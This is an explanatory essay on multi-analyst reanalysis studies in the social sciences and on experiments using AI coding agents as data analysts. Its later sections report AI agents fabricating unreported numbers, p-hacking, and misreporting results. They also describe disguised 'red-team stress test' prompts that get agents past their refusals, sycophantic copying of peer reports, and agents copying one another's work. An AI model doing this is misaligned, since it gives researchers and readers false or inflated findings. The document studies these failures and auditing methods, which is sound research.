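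Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested the objection with claims from a random sample of published articles. At least five researchers reanalysed the data behind each of 100 claims, one per article, for a total of 504 reanalyses by 457 people. About three-quarters of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion, but only about a third of the claims were supported by every researcher who reanalysed them.

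### Choosing the claims

The articles came from a sample of 600, drawn from about 30,000 that appeared in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. The journals covered economics, psychology, political science, criminology, education and other fields. The organisers kept only articles whose data they could obtain, and dropped any whose results someone had tried and failed to reproduce. Nobody had tried to reproduce the results of nine of the final 100.

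Each claim had to state the direction of an effect and match a single significant result in the article. The organisers cut rhetoric, so that "dramatically increased" became "…increased", and excluded articles whose claims were all too ambiguous to match with one result. The sample is a fair answer to the objection because it leaves out the vaguest claims. But the organisers also wanted claims in ordinary language rather than statistical terms. One claim was that "prior violent militarized conflict" increases "the salience of the proliferation threat", and an analyst still had to decide how to measure both. Aczel and colleagues could not test how much of the disagreement came from such wording, though they think it plausibly contributed.

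The reanalysts were volunteers who picked claims close to their expertise and worked alone, in return for co-authorship and $100 per reanalysis. They received the original article and the data, and did two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to state one conclusion. In the second, they reported a single statistical result to compare with one in the article. The organisers sometimes fixed details of the second task, such as which observations to exclude, but never the statistical method.

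### Two different results of 34%

To compare effects measured in different units, the organisers converted them to *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For the ten clinic patients, removing the score of 40 changes d from 0.42 to -1.71, because both the difference in means and the standard deviation change.

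| | Effect size (second task) | Conclusion (first task) |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalyses that matched the original | 34% within 0.05, 57% within 0.20 | 74% |
| Claims for which every reanalysis matched | 5% within 0.05, 23% within 0.20 | 34% |

For 34% of claims, every reanalyst reached the original conclusion. Coincidentally, 34% of individual reanalyses had an effect size within 0.05 of the original.

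A margin of 0.05 is strict. If the original effect was 0.40, a reanalysis that gives 0.46 counts as different, though hardly anyone would act differently because of a gap that small. In an experiment with 100 people in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.14, nearly three times the margin. A margin of 0.20 is generous, since it treats 0.40 and 0.21 as the same result, but 43% of the reanalyses still fell outside it.

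Some of these differences may come from the conversion. One common formula turns a t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) into d = 2t/√df, where df is roughly the number of observations. Suppose two analysts estimate an effect of 2 points from about 100 observations, but one controls for age and so gets a standard error of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Their t-statistics are 5 and 4, which convert to d values of 1.0 and 0.8, even though their estimates of the effect are the same. Aczel and colleagues warn that such conversions rest on assumptions that may not hold. They could compare only 396 of the 504 reanalyses with the original in this way.

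The conclusions are easier to compare. Of the 504 reanalyses, 371 supported the original claim, 122 found no effect or were inconclusive, and 11 found an effect in the opposite direction. As with the brain scans, some of the 122 may have narrowly missed a threshold that the original result had narrowly passed.

The share of claims with unanimous support depends on how many people reanalyse each one. If every reanalyst had an independent 74% chance of supporting the original claim, five reanalysts would all support it for about 22% of claims (0.74⁵). The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that some claims are much more robust than others. Unanimous support would probably have been less common with more reanalysts per claim. A claim that 90% of all qualified analysts would support has a 59% chance of unanimous support from five of them, but only 35% from ten. Majority support depends less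 on the number of reanalysts, and more than half the reanalysts supported the original conclusion for 80 of the 100 claims.

On average, 26% of reanalyses reached a different conclusion from the published one. In the brain-scan project, an average of 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. The two figures have different baselines, but they give little reason to think the brain-scan project had unusually high disagreement.

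### Smaller effects the second time

Excluding values above 5, the mean effect size was 0.73 in the original studies and 0.49 in the reanalyses. The medians were closer, at 0.43 and 0.35, so some very large original effects account for much of the drop in the mean. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have favoured larger effects, the reanalysts may have favoured smaller ones, or both.

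The way the claims were selected could also produce a drop in effect size, even if no researcher favoured a particular result. Every claim in the sample rested on a significant result. Suppose three defensible analyses of a dataset give effects of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, and only the largest is significant. If the original authors choose among the three at random, their claim can enter the sample only if they choose the 0.50. Reanalysts who also choose at random will get 0.35 on average.

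### Experiments and observational studies

The 36 claims from experiments were more robust than the 64 from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. Aczel and colleagues report that 82% of reanalyses of experiments reached the original conclusion, compared with 69% for observational studies. Effect sizes were within 0.05 of the original in 44% of reanalyses of experiments and 28% of those of observational studies. Support was unanimous for 47% of the experimental claims and 27% of the observational ones. The organisers ran no significance tests because they considered the study exploratory. The gap in unanimous support is about 20 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 1 to 40, so its size is very uncertain.

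There is good reason to expect some gap. In the soccer data, controlling for a player's position can change what the analyst is estimating, because position is related to skin tone. In an experiment, researchers assign the treatment at random, so it has no systematic relationship with age, income or anything else that came before it, and controlling for those variables should make little difference to the estimate. Aczel and colleagues add that experimenters have more control over how they collect data and usually record fewer variables. Analysts of an experiment can still disagree about whom to exclude or how to measure the outcome, and 19 of the 36 experimental claims had at least one dissenting reanalyst.

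The organisers found no similar pattern for other characteristics. Large samples did not make disagreement less common, which fits Leamer's point that a bigger sample does not reduce uncertainty about the model. Reanalysts who rated their expertise higher were no closer to the original results, but most rated themselves highly, so there were few beginners to compare them with.

Other volunteers rated the quality of some of the analyses from written descriptions. Of the 25 analyses they rated as medium quality, 84% reached the original conclusion, compared with 73% of the 74 they rated as high quality. That gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison also covers only analyses that the raters had already found acceptable, and they did not check the code. Aczel and colleagues point out that quality ratings did not explain the results of the finance project either, which is true of the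 finance organisers' preregistered analysis but not of their final one.

### Is 26% too high or too low?

Two features of the project probably made disagreement look rarer than it is. The reanalysts could see how the original authors had analysed the data and may have followed them. Aczel and colleagues considered hiding the methods, but many articles mix the theory with the analysis, so hiding the methods could have made the claim hard to understand. The organisers also excluded articles that failed reproduction or had no available data, and these may be less robust than the rest.

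Weak reanalyses would have had the opposite effect. Some reanalysts had trouble opening or interpreting the datasets, and people new to a dataset can miss things its owners know. Some reanalysts may also have wanted to find something new. The original analyses may have been weak too, and the organisers say they don't know which group's work went through better quality control. The 26% therefore includes both defensible differences and mistakes, in unknown proportions.

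### Blue tits and eucalyptus seedlings

Ecologists have run a similar test with only two questions but far more analysts for each. For *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 246 analysts in more than 170 teams and let them choose between two unpublished datasets.

One dataset came from an experiment on blue tits in an English wood. Researchers moved newly hatched chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller, and later measured 3,720 chicks. The question was how much competition with siblings affects the chicks' growth. The other came from a survey of 351 plots in Australia, and the question was how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The table shows how many teams reached each conclusion.

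| Conclusion | Siblings and chick growth | Grass and eucalyptus seedlings |
|---|---|---|
| Negative relationship | 64 | 18 |
| No relationship found | 5 | 31 |
| Mixed | 5 | 8 |
| Positive relationship | 0 | 6 |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that experiments are more robust, because the blue tit estimates were not closer together than the eucalyptus estimates once the most extreme were removed. Gould and colleagues expressed each effect as a correlation r, rescaled as Zr = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which leaves small correlations almost unchanged and stretches large ones. They then estimated τ², the variance of the estimates beyond what sampling error would typically produce. After they removed the two highest and two lowest estimates from each dataset, τ² was 0.07 for the blue tits and 0.01 for the eucalyptus.

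The teams agreed more about the blue tits because the average effect, -0.35, was far enough from zero for estimates to vary a lot without changing sign. The average for the eucalyptus was -0.09, so small differences were enough to turn a negative relationship into a positive one. Agreement on a conclusion therefore depends on both the strength of the effect and how much the analyses differ. If the experiments in Aczel and colleagues' sample had larger effects, that could explain some of the closer agreement on their conclusions, but not the closer agreement on effect sizes.

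The outliers made a large difference to the eucalyptus results. Before Gould and colleagues removed them, τ² was 0.27. The most extreme estimate was -4.47, which corresponds to a correlation of -0.9997 and is hard to believe for a field survey. The outlying analyses either used a small part of the data (18 plots in one case) or averaged it heavily.

The highest and lowest blue tit estimates came from a single analyst, who used the same model for the chicks' weight and for the length of a leg bone. The model included the number of chicks just after the researchers moved them and the number two weeks after hatching, which had a correlation of 0.89. When two variables are that strongly correlated, a regression can't reliably divide the effect between them. If each extra chick reduces weight by 1 unit, the program might assign -1 to the first count and 0 to the second, or +2 and -3, and fit the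 data almost equally well. A reader who looked only at the estimate for the first count would see a negative effect in one case and a positive effect in the other.

Reviewers rated each team's methods without seeing the results, and their ratings were not strongly related to how far an estimate was from the average. But when Gould and colleagues removed every analysis that at least one reviewer had called unpublishable, τ² for the eucalyptus fell from 0.27 to 0.01, so the reviewers seem to have caught the worst outliers. For the blue tits it stayed at 0.08. Restricting the eucalyptus analyses to teams with at least one member who claimed to be highly proficient or expert in statistics raised τ² to 0.58, about twice the figure for all teams.

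### Letting analysts choose the measures

Aczel and colleagues' reanalysts could look up how the original authors had measured each concept, which may be one reason only 2% of them found an opposite effect. Analysts in the follow-up to the soccer study had no such guide, and some found significant effects in opposite directions. In that follow-up, *Same data, different conclusions*, Schweinsberg, Feldman and colleagues (2021) asked analysts whether scientists' gender and professional status affect how much they talk in group meetings. Analysts could define status by job title, university ranking, citations, or some combination.

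The organisers excluded analyses with statistical errors, too little detail or code that did not reproduce the results, but the opposite findings were among the 29 that remained. A multiverse analysis showed that the choice of measures explained variation in the results that statistical choices, such as control variables, could not.

These choices matter because "status" can mean several things. A young researcher with many citations has high status by one measure and low by another, and the two measures need not predict talkativeness in the same way. Schweinsberg and colleagues think the soccer study underestimated disagreement because it fixed the measures in advance. Someone asking whether referees are racially biased could also have looked at yellow cards, offside calls or stoppage time.

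### Why preregistration would not remove the disagreement

Researchers who *preregister* a study publish their analysis plan before they see the results, so they can't choose the analysis that gives the answer they want. Aczel and colleagues expect universal preregistration to reduce or remove the gap between original and reanalysed effects, but to have little impact on how much analysts differ, because a plan restricts only the researchers who wrote it.

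Preregistration solves the problem that Gelman and Loken described, because the analyst's choices no longer depend on the data. But another researcher can preregister different choices and get an equally valid p-value with a different estimate. If one analyst at the clinic had preregistered a comparison of means and another a comparison of medians, they would still have reported +5 and -2, and preregistration would not have made either comparison the better measure of recovery.

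Schweinsberg and colleagues make the same argument and extend it to *blinded analysis*, in which someone temporarily relabels or recodes the variables so that the analyst can't tell which result would support the hypothesis. Blinding prevents bias towards a desired result, but honest analysts will still choose different methods.

The immigration project gives some evidence for this view, because every team submitted a plan before running its models and the teams still reached conflicting conclusions. But there was no comparison group without plans, so the project can't show whether the plans reduced disagreement. Preregistration might still help, because if a plan states the estimand precisely, readers can at least see when two analysts have answered different questions.

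Replication has a similar limit, because researchers who repeat a study usually repeat its analysis too. Aczel and colleagues suggest running the competing analyses on each new dataset. If one analysis supports the claim every time and another never does, the choice between them affects the result systematically, and researchers can investigate why. If the analysis that supports the claim changes at random from one dataset to the next, there may be nothing about the methods to explain.

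## AI analysts on one dataset: how instructions shift the conclusion

A single paragraph of instructions can make an AI analyst more likely to reach a particular conclusion. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 analyses in which language models tested the same hypotheses under different instructions. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made little difference. But the share of analyses that found the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when models were told to search for support than when they were told to be sceptical.

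### Three questions and five personas

Bertran and colleagues used the soccer data, an experiment on programmers by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys.

| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer | Referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
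| Programming | AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer | Ratio of average time with AI to average time without it, allowing for differences between developers |
| Voter surveys | People who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely | Standardised regression coefficient of TV news on the mismatch between the two |

The researchers fixed the estimand so that analysts would not disagree merely because some reported odds ratios and others differences in risk. Some of the ambiguity of the original soccer study remains, because the analysts still chose their own control variables.

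Each AI analyst was a language model with a Python session, a command line and a file editor. It wrote code, ran it, read the output and decided what to do next, for up to 250 messages or an hour. It had to deliver a report, code that reproduced the results, an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, and a p-value. It also had to call the hypothesis "supported" or "not supported", with inconclusive evidence counting as "not supported". The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025.

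The instructions came in five versions, which Bertran and colleagues call *personas*:

- **Standard:** analyse the data rigorously and report every choice.
- **Negative:** the same, but you suspect that the hypothesis is false.
- **Positive:** the same, but you are convinced that it is true, and the user needs the result for a top journal.
- **Confirmation-seeking:** search exhaustively for the specification that most favours the hypothesis and present it as the main result, without fabricating anything.
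- **Strong confirmation-seeking:** the same, with an order in capital letters to maximise the evidence by whatever means, and a request to keep the purpose of the exercise out of the report.

### An auditor that reads the transcript

In pilot runs, some AI analysts confidently reported results they had never computed, and others repeated the published soccer findings from memory. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes two newer agents that correctly judged under ordinary prompts that an analysis could not be completed. When prompted to confirm the published findings, the same agents made up plausible but wrong numbers to fill the gaps, drawing on the article itself.

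Bertran and colleagues therefore added an AI auditor, a separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they told to act as a journal reviewer. It read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, so it could check the numbers in the report against that output. It scored each run from 0 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including whether the analysis targeted the right estimand, whether the methods suited the data, and whether the conclusion followed from the size and uncertainty of the estimate. It then chose one of four verdicts, from "Compliant" to "Noncompliant". If it could not find the claimed results in the transcript, it had to give zero on every dimension.

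Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The table shows the percentage that failed.

| Model | Negative | Standard | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strong confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

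The auditor's comments mentioned specification search and exaggerated conclusions much more often for the two confirmation-seeking personas, which suggests that it was catching the intended problem. But some of these runs may have lost points for following their instructions, which called for one-sided tests (tests that look for an effect only in the predicted direction), while the auditor's criteria called for two-sided p-values.

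The auditor was also inconsistent at catching errors that were easy to check. In under 1% of runs, the analyst got the direction wrong, for example by calling a hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way. Bertran and colleagues corrected these errors with a simple program that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis.

### How far the conclusions moved

Runs that passed the audit still gave a wide range of estimates, and on the TV news question even the direction of the effect varied. Analysts differed in how many control variables they used, which regression they ran, how they calculated standard errors and how they combined election years.

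In all three datasets, a larger share of runs supported the hypothesis under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one. The gap was smallest for TV news, at 34 percentage points, and largest for the programming experiment, at 66. The negative and positive personas differed only modestly, much as human analysts' prior beliefs had little connection with their results in the soccer study. Excluding the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap between the negative and strong confirmation-seeking personas, especially for the programming data, but did not close it.

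The confirmation-seeking versions changed many things at once, so it is hard to say which instruction mattered most. They encouraged analysts to transform variables, define subgroups and try many kinds of model, and told them not to correct for the number of tests. They also asked for one-sided tests, which could change a verdict even if an analyst ran only one model. An estimate in the predicted direction with a two-sided p-value of 0.08 has a one-sided p-value of 0.04, which is below the usual threshold.

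### The same instructions, different results

Some of the variation would remain even if every analyst had the same persona. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran the same task 480 times across six models, with ten runs for each combination of settings. The models had to combine 12 years of records on public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year, and estimate how that rate was related to the number of appointments.

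Runs with identical settings often gave different slopes, some positive and some negative. This happened even at a *temperature* of zero, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next word. The estimates formed clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace mainly to data preparation. For example, only some programs dropped records that named no department, so the regressions used different observations. Huntington-Klein and Portner found something similar among human teams.

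The conclusions varied less than the slopes. Most runs found no significant relationship, and only a few could have led a reader to a different conclusion. Cui and Alexander's models also wrote their code in one go, without seeing the output or fixing mistakes, so agents that can revise their work might vary less. Still, an experimenter would learn very little from running each persona once, because the difference between two runs could be due to chance.

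Specifying the method in more detail may reduce this variation. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of Pope and Pope, one of the human teams in the soccer study, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original result, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion.

This looks more encouraging than Huntington-Klein and Portner's experiment, where a prescribed design did not bring human teams' results closer together. AI analysts may follow written instructions more closely than people do, but the soccer data also needed much less preparation than the American survey data the human teams used, and the test covered only one team's method. The clustering shows that Pope and Pope described their analysis well enough for others to repeat it. That is useful to know about a published result,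 but it doesn't show that they chose the right analysis.

### Asking for a significant result

Simpler instructions than the confirmation-seeking ones may be enough to get a researcher the answer they want. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling this scientific misconduct. But when the researchers described the search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater for research designs that left more choices open.

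Bertran and colleagues similarly disguised their confirmation-seeking instructions, calling the exercise a "red-team stress test" and presenting the search as a way to find the strongest support the data could give. Their results therefore show how AI analysts behave when a biased search sounds legitimate. The analysts might have refused a blunter request more often.

More recent models search for significance even without such a disguise. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test chosen in advance. An analyst would have to run about 15 independent tests and report the best one to reach 54% by chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54),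 and about 41 to reach 88%.

The request did not name a hypothesis, so the agents had more freedom than Bertran and colleagues' analysts. They may also have taken "compelling" to mean "significant", which is a natural reading. But a busy researcher could easily write such a prompt without intending misconduct.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that works because an AI analyst, unlike a human one, can start again with no memory of what it found. They rerun the agent on random subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. They then calculate a multiplier, λ, which is how often the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value looks favourable, divided by how often it chooses it overall. If the true effect is zero, then for a reported p-value of 0.03:

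Pr(p ≤ 0.03 given that the agent chose this analysis) = 0.03 × λ

An agent that chooses the analysis equally often whatever the result has a λ of 1, and its p-value needs no correction. With a λ of 2, the corrected p-value is 0.06. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, but it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant as when it was not. In a test on minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same specification.

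In simulations, the correction lowered the false positive rate to nearly 5%. It assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the results, so it cannot correct for a user who keeps rewording the prompt until they get the answer they want. It also doesn't show whether the analysis answers the question the researcher cares about.

### Can a belief alone shift the result?

Bertran and colleagues found that a stated belief had little effect, but Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a clear effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs on four questions, including the one about immigration and welfare, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, could see its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models as its finding.

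Agents given pro-immigration instructions reported effects of immigration on support for welfare that were 0.020 higher on average than those reported by agents given anti-immigration instructions. The two groups' estimates were almost identical in the first round. They moved apart as the agents decided what to try next, and further apart when each agent chose its final model. In one case, two agents saw similar small negative estimates. One took its estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed its estimate to differences between countries and adjusted for them. A smaller gap of 0.008 appeared even after Miao and colleagues had shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so the agents could disagree even without a real effect. Fixing the estimand in advance did not remove the gap between the groups.

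Miao and colleagues compare the agents' gap of 0.020 with a gap of 0.028 between human teams and say that the agents reproduced 72% of the human "ideological gap". This comparison is doubtful because they labelled human teams anti-immigration if the teams strongly believed the hypothesis before seeing the data. In the human teams' project, that belief had almost no correlation with views on immigration law. The gap between the agents does not depend on this label.

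*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the same immigration data and got a different result. The researchers ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT 5.5) 20 times each under every set of instructions. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies barely changed the average estimate, which went from -0.008 to -0.007 for both. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

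The two studies used different AI models, but how much the agents searched may matter more. Miao and colleagues required 100 statistical models and showed each agent its earlier results, so a slight preference could influence one choice after another. Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents decide when to stop, and Codex ran only about 18 statistical models per run. They also averaged every estimate in a run, which would hide bias in the agent's choice of a final estimate. If this explanation is right, a stated belief is fairly harmless in a short analysis but becomes more of a problem as the agent tries more specifications.

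When Alizadeh and colleagues instructed AI agents to select results that favoured the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, while Codex went from three to five. Yet Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, with the average share that were negative and significant rising from 19% to 26%.

The biased instructions mostly changed how Claude Code turned the estimates into a conclusion. Under neutral instructions, half of its conclusions included a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of the six survey questions to show a significant negative effect. Under the biased instructions, only two of 20 did. Twelve of those 20 plans stated no rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis. The missing rule did not cause this by itself, but it left the agent free to reach the conclusion the user wanted. Under neutral instructions, nine plans also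 lacked a rule, and only two of those runs supported the hypothesis.

Balani and Panda's own experiment shows that wording can change a conclusion even when there is no analysis to do. They gave a language model finished summaries of results and varied only the request. When they asked it to be "as brutally critical as possible" about a genuine effect, 29 of 30 reports wrongly cast doubt on the effect, compared with none of 30 under a neutral request. When they asked it to look for signs of an effect in a study too small to show whether there was one, all 30 reports overstated the evidence, most by calling the result a convincing null rather than claiming an effect. Another model judged these reports, and some of the criticisms it counted as errors, such as that the sample was small, could be fair.

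More capable models may still be swayed by instructions. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested 14 models on simulated data about hospital mergers, where the true effect was known. The models most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral instructions often shifted their conclusions most when the prompt hinted at a desired answer. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable analyst sees more ways to analyse the data and is better at guessing what the user wants. Codex's conclusions changed little under biased instructions, which suggests that capable models don't inevitably have this problem.

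### How far to trust the audit

The claim that defensible AI analyses disagree depends on the auditor, because the auditor decides which analyses are defensible. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to evaluate such auditors. Their auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did one of the analysts, and that analyst had the lowest failure rate overall. It may have done the best work, or the auditor may have been more lenient towards methods it would have chosen itself. Finding out which would require independent reviews of the same runs.

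Miao and colleagues compared their AI reviewer with people, and used a different company's model from the one that wrote the analyses. The AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 final analyses. For a sample of 40, three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field rated each analysis, and a majority passed 78%. The AI agreed with the human majority on 70%. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two reviewers who each passed 78% at random would agree on about 66% (0.78² + 0.22²). Miao and colleagues prefer a statistic designed for such lopsided ratings, which puts the agreement at a moderate 0.52. On the same statistic, the human reviewers agreed with one another even less, at 0.30, so they don't provide a firm standard for judging the AI.

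Another limit is that the 34 to 66 points come from models from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to the same instructions. Gunsilius and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the problem has gone away, but they ran a different test.

Training data is a smaller worry. The soccer study is famous, so the models had probably read its conclusions, which may have helped them match Pope and Pope's estimate. But prior exposure can't explain the effect of the personas in general, because the largest gap was on the programming data, which Bertran and colleagues consider too recent for the models to have seen.

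How much of the analysis an auditor can read may matter as much as which model does the auditing. Miao and colleagues' reviewers saw a summary of the final specification, about as much as a journal reader would see, and passed analyses from opposing personas at similar rates. Bertran and colleagues' auditor saw the whole transcript and failed more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs. Their analysts had been told to search through specifications, which made the problem easier to spot, but a reviewer who sees only the chosen specification cannot tell how many others the analyst tried first.

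## 150 AI agents on market data: peer review, imitation and listing every analysis

The human finance study took the equivalent of about 27 years of work. In a November 2026 paper, Gao and Xiao repeated its design with 150 AI agents, which took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The agents disagreed too, and peer review by other AI agents did not bring their estimates closer together. Gao and Xiao then had a few agents list the defensible analyses of a published result, run a selection of them and report how many supported it.

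### Dollars or shares?

The agents were 100 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 of Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each analysed ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and estimated the average yearly change in six features of its market. Gao and Xiao ran each agent in its own sealed environment because agents in trial runs had found and copied one another's work.

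| Feature | Median trend (% a year) | Nonstandard error | Most influential choice | Share of variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | -0.06 | 2.43 | Signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) | -6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
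| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | -10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

Almost all the disagreement about trading volume came from a single choice, whether to measure it in dollars or in shares. Agents that added up the dollar value of trades found that volume rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both results are right, because dollar volume is the number of shares times their price. Its growth is roughly the growth in shares plus the growth in price, so the two trends are consistent if the price rose by about 10.7% a year. Every agent's volume estimate was statistically significant, so more data would not have resolved the disagreement.

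This example also shows a weakness of the nonstandard error, which can be low simply because the analysts have the same habits. Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares, so the lower quartile came from the share estimates and the upper quartile from the dollar estimates. The nonstandard error was therefore just the distance between the two answers, and within each group it was at most 0.25. If only 30 agents had counted shares, both quartiles would have come from the dollar group and the nonstandard error would have been close to zero, even with the two answers just as far apart. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 counted shares and the nonstandard error was only 1.7.

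The two Claude models tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next. All the Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price changes over long and short periods. On three of the six questions, Opus agents were also much more likely than Sonnet agents to use logarithms. An experiment with only Opus agents would not have shown that the choice between autocorrelation and variance ratios mattered.

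The agents that chose autocorrelation differed on whether to use its absolute value or keep its sign. In an efficient market, autocorrelation is zero. If it moves from -0.02 to -0.04, the signed value falls but the absolute value doubles. Agents that used absolute values found a median rise of 1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%.

All 150 agents fitted a trend line, whereas most human teams in the finance study averaged the percentage changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao take this as evidence that AI agents explore fewer options than people do, though they admit that their instructions may have nudged the agents towards trend lines. The narrower range probably helped here, since averaging percentage changes produced the most absurd trends in the human study. But if all the agents had made the same poor choice, their results would not have revealed it.

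### Peer review and imitation

In the second stage, two AI reviewers, one running on each Claude model, rated every report and described the main weaknesses in its methods. The agents then revised their work, and 42% switched to a different measure, but the nonstandard error changed by less than 11% on every question.

The revisions had no common direction. On trading volume, 41% of agents moved towards the median estimate and 40% moved away from it. Across all six questions, 28% moved towards it and 36% moved away. Review can reduce this kind of disagreement only if reviewers tend to prefer the same option. One reviewer can reasonably object that dollar volume rises whenever prices do, and another that counting shares treats a $200 share and a $600 share alike. If both objections are equally persuasive, some agents switch from each measure to the other and the dispersion stays the same.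 The reviews may still have improved the work in ways that the nonstandard error does not measure. The result matches Huntington-Klein and Portner's randomised test with human teams.

In the third stage, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its own again. Among agents that settled on the same measure, dispersion fell by 80% to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios, the measure used in the top-rated reports.

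The way agents changed their measure of trading volume shows why Gao and Xiao call this imitation. After reading the reports, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a convincing argument for counting shares, the agents already counting shares would have had no reason to switch. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the swap and suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what other people seem to want or believe.

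The group as a whole did not converge after the swap either. If about 90 agents had counted dollars and 60 had counted shares, as in the first stage, then 78 would have moved to shares and 41 to dollars. That would leave 97 agents counting shares and 53 counting dollars, enough on each side to keep the nonstandard error near 10.7. Across all the agents, dispersion fell on some questions and rose on others. The paper's abstract says that reading the reports "collapses" the dispersion, but this is true only among agents using the same measure.

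Imitation explains the results on market efficiency better than those on volume. Agents copying the same five reports should all have moved in the same direction, unless different agents copied different reports. The study also had no control group that revised its work a third time without seeing the reports. Researchers could separate imitation from persuasion by giving some agents weak reports and telling them these had the highest ratings.

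### Listing the analyses instead

Much of the 150 agents' work was repetitive because they kept rediscovering the same few forks. Gao and Xiao propose a six-step alternative, *agentic multiverse analysis*, which starts from a published paper and its data. One agent lists the forks, and the others assess them.

1. An agent records the paper's main claim and estimate, and a person checks the record. Another agent recalculates the estimate from the authors' data. Nothing else happens until the two match.
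2. An agent lists every option it can think of for each decision in the analysis, including options it suspects are wrong. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A different agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It considers whether the option estimates the quantity in the paper's claim, whether the method suits the study's design, and whether the option merely duplicates another. It then picks the four to eight decisions that seem most important and chooses the significance test.
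4. An agent writes and runs a program that combines the valid options for those decisions in every possible way, adds a few questionable ones, and holds everything else fixed. This usually gives 100 to 250 specifications.
5. Another agent reviews the code and sends it back until no serious error remains.
6. Two more agents compare the most influential choices with what the authors wrote about them, and assemble a report in which a script generates every number.

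The median cost was $56 per paper. The agent in step 3 works before anyone has calculated the alternative estimates, so it cannot reject an option because of its result. In this respect the procedure resembles preregistration.

Gao and Xiao summarise the results with three numbers. The *sign consistency rate* is the share of valid specifications whose estimate has the same sign as the published one. The *survival rate* is the share whose estimate has the same sign and is statistically significant at the 0.05 level under the chosen test. A fork's *invalidation rate* is the difference between the highest and lowest survival rates among its options. If a result survives in 58% of specifications with one definition of the outcome and 2% with another, that fork has an invalidation rate of 56 percentage points.

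### Ten published papers

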